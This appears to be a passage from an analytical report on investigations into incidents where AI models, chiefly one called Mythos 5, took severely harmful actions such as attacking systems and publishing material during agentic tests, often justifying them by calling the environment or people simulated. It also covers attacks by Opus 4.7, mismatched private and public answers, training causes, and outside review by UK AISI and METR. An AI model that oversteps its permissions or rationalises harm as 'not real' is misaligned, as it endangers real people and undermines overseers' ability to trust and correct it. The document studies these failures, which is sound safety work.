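The investigators have good causal evidence about the things they could edit in a transcript. A recent instruction about scope stopped Mythos 5 in most reruns, and a notice about permission greatly reduced the attacks by Opus 4.7. Because these results compare the same model under different conditions, they are less sensitive to errors by the AI graders that classified most of the outputs. The evidence about internal states is only correlational. The investigators did not report suppressing or strengthening a "this is real" representation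 to see whether Mythos 5 acted differently. The assessment therefore gives a causal account of what influenced the decision, but not of the internal steps that produced it.

The account also covers only a small part of a long run. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions, and the main experiment with clues about reality examined two of them, actions 58 and 67, both long before the model published anything. The NLA evidence covers 44 scattered actions. Nobody has traced how the model got from a particular tool output to the decision to continue, or estimated how much of that decision the stated belief explains.

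Anthropic looked for an explanation in the model's training. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that the environment was simulated, which was true there. The final training also omitted some tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not succeed. Anthropic left them out partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and it now considers this a mistake. A version trained with a broader set of such tasks scored 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. These findings are useful evidence about why Mythos 5 tends to reason this way, but they can't show what produced a particular decision, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

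At least three explanations remain possible. Biased reasoning may have led Mythos 5 to sincerely believe that the internet was simulated, and it may have been willing to act unless it was almost certain that the internet was real. It may have had no stable belief and continued mainly because it had already started. Or it may have represented the internet as real while writing the opposite. The explicit line that stopped the original upload is evidence against complete indifference. The fading effect of reminders supports the second explanation, and the more candid private answers slightly support the third. More than one explanation could have been true at different points in the run.

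In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and in all of those runs it described something as fake. In 76% of them it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24% it accepted that the infrastructure was real but said that the people were bots or actors. These statements were often correct, because the environment was simulated. We would expect these results whether the model attacked only when it believed that no one would suffer or had already decided to attack and wrote whatever justified this, so we cannot use them to determine which happened.

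The label "belief" also needs support. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. One answer is to specify how a model with a given belief should behave. If Mythos 5 believed that the internet was simulated, its private and public answers should agree, and its actions should change when the belief does. Its private and public answers disagreed, and its actions changed with the belief only when the evidence was unambiguous. The July claim was therefore too strong, but the results do not justify the opposite claim that Mythos 5 knew it was attacking real systems.

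### Outside checks

A developer that explains its own model's harmful decision has an interest in the answer, so outside checks are especially important. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check Anthropic's quotations and reclassify the model's statements. The transcript is not enough to repeat the NLA and T-lens analyses, which require the model's activations.

The UK AISI investigation is the most substantial outside evidence so far. It examined a different incident, ran its own experiments, and reached a similar conclusion about biased reasoning. It was not fully independent, because the two organisations shared and discussed their findings. The institute had also run the test in which its incident occurred, so it had to explain its own conduct as well.

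Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the four incidents from Anthropic's own tests. METR gets access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. UK AISI is also giving METR its transcripts. While assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which led it to the incident involving Opus 4.6.

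As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic initially ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend. In October, METR published a different review, which shows how limited an outside check can be. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's own report, which the reviewers could not check against transcripts or models. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

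The incident investigation has much broader access, but its published terms do not mention activations. METR would need activations, or new NLA results from Anthropic, to find out how often the descriptions contain "this is real" when a model is actually in a simulation.
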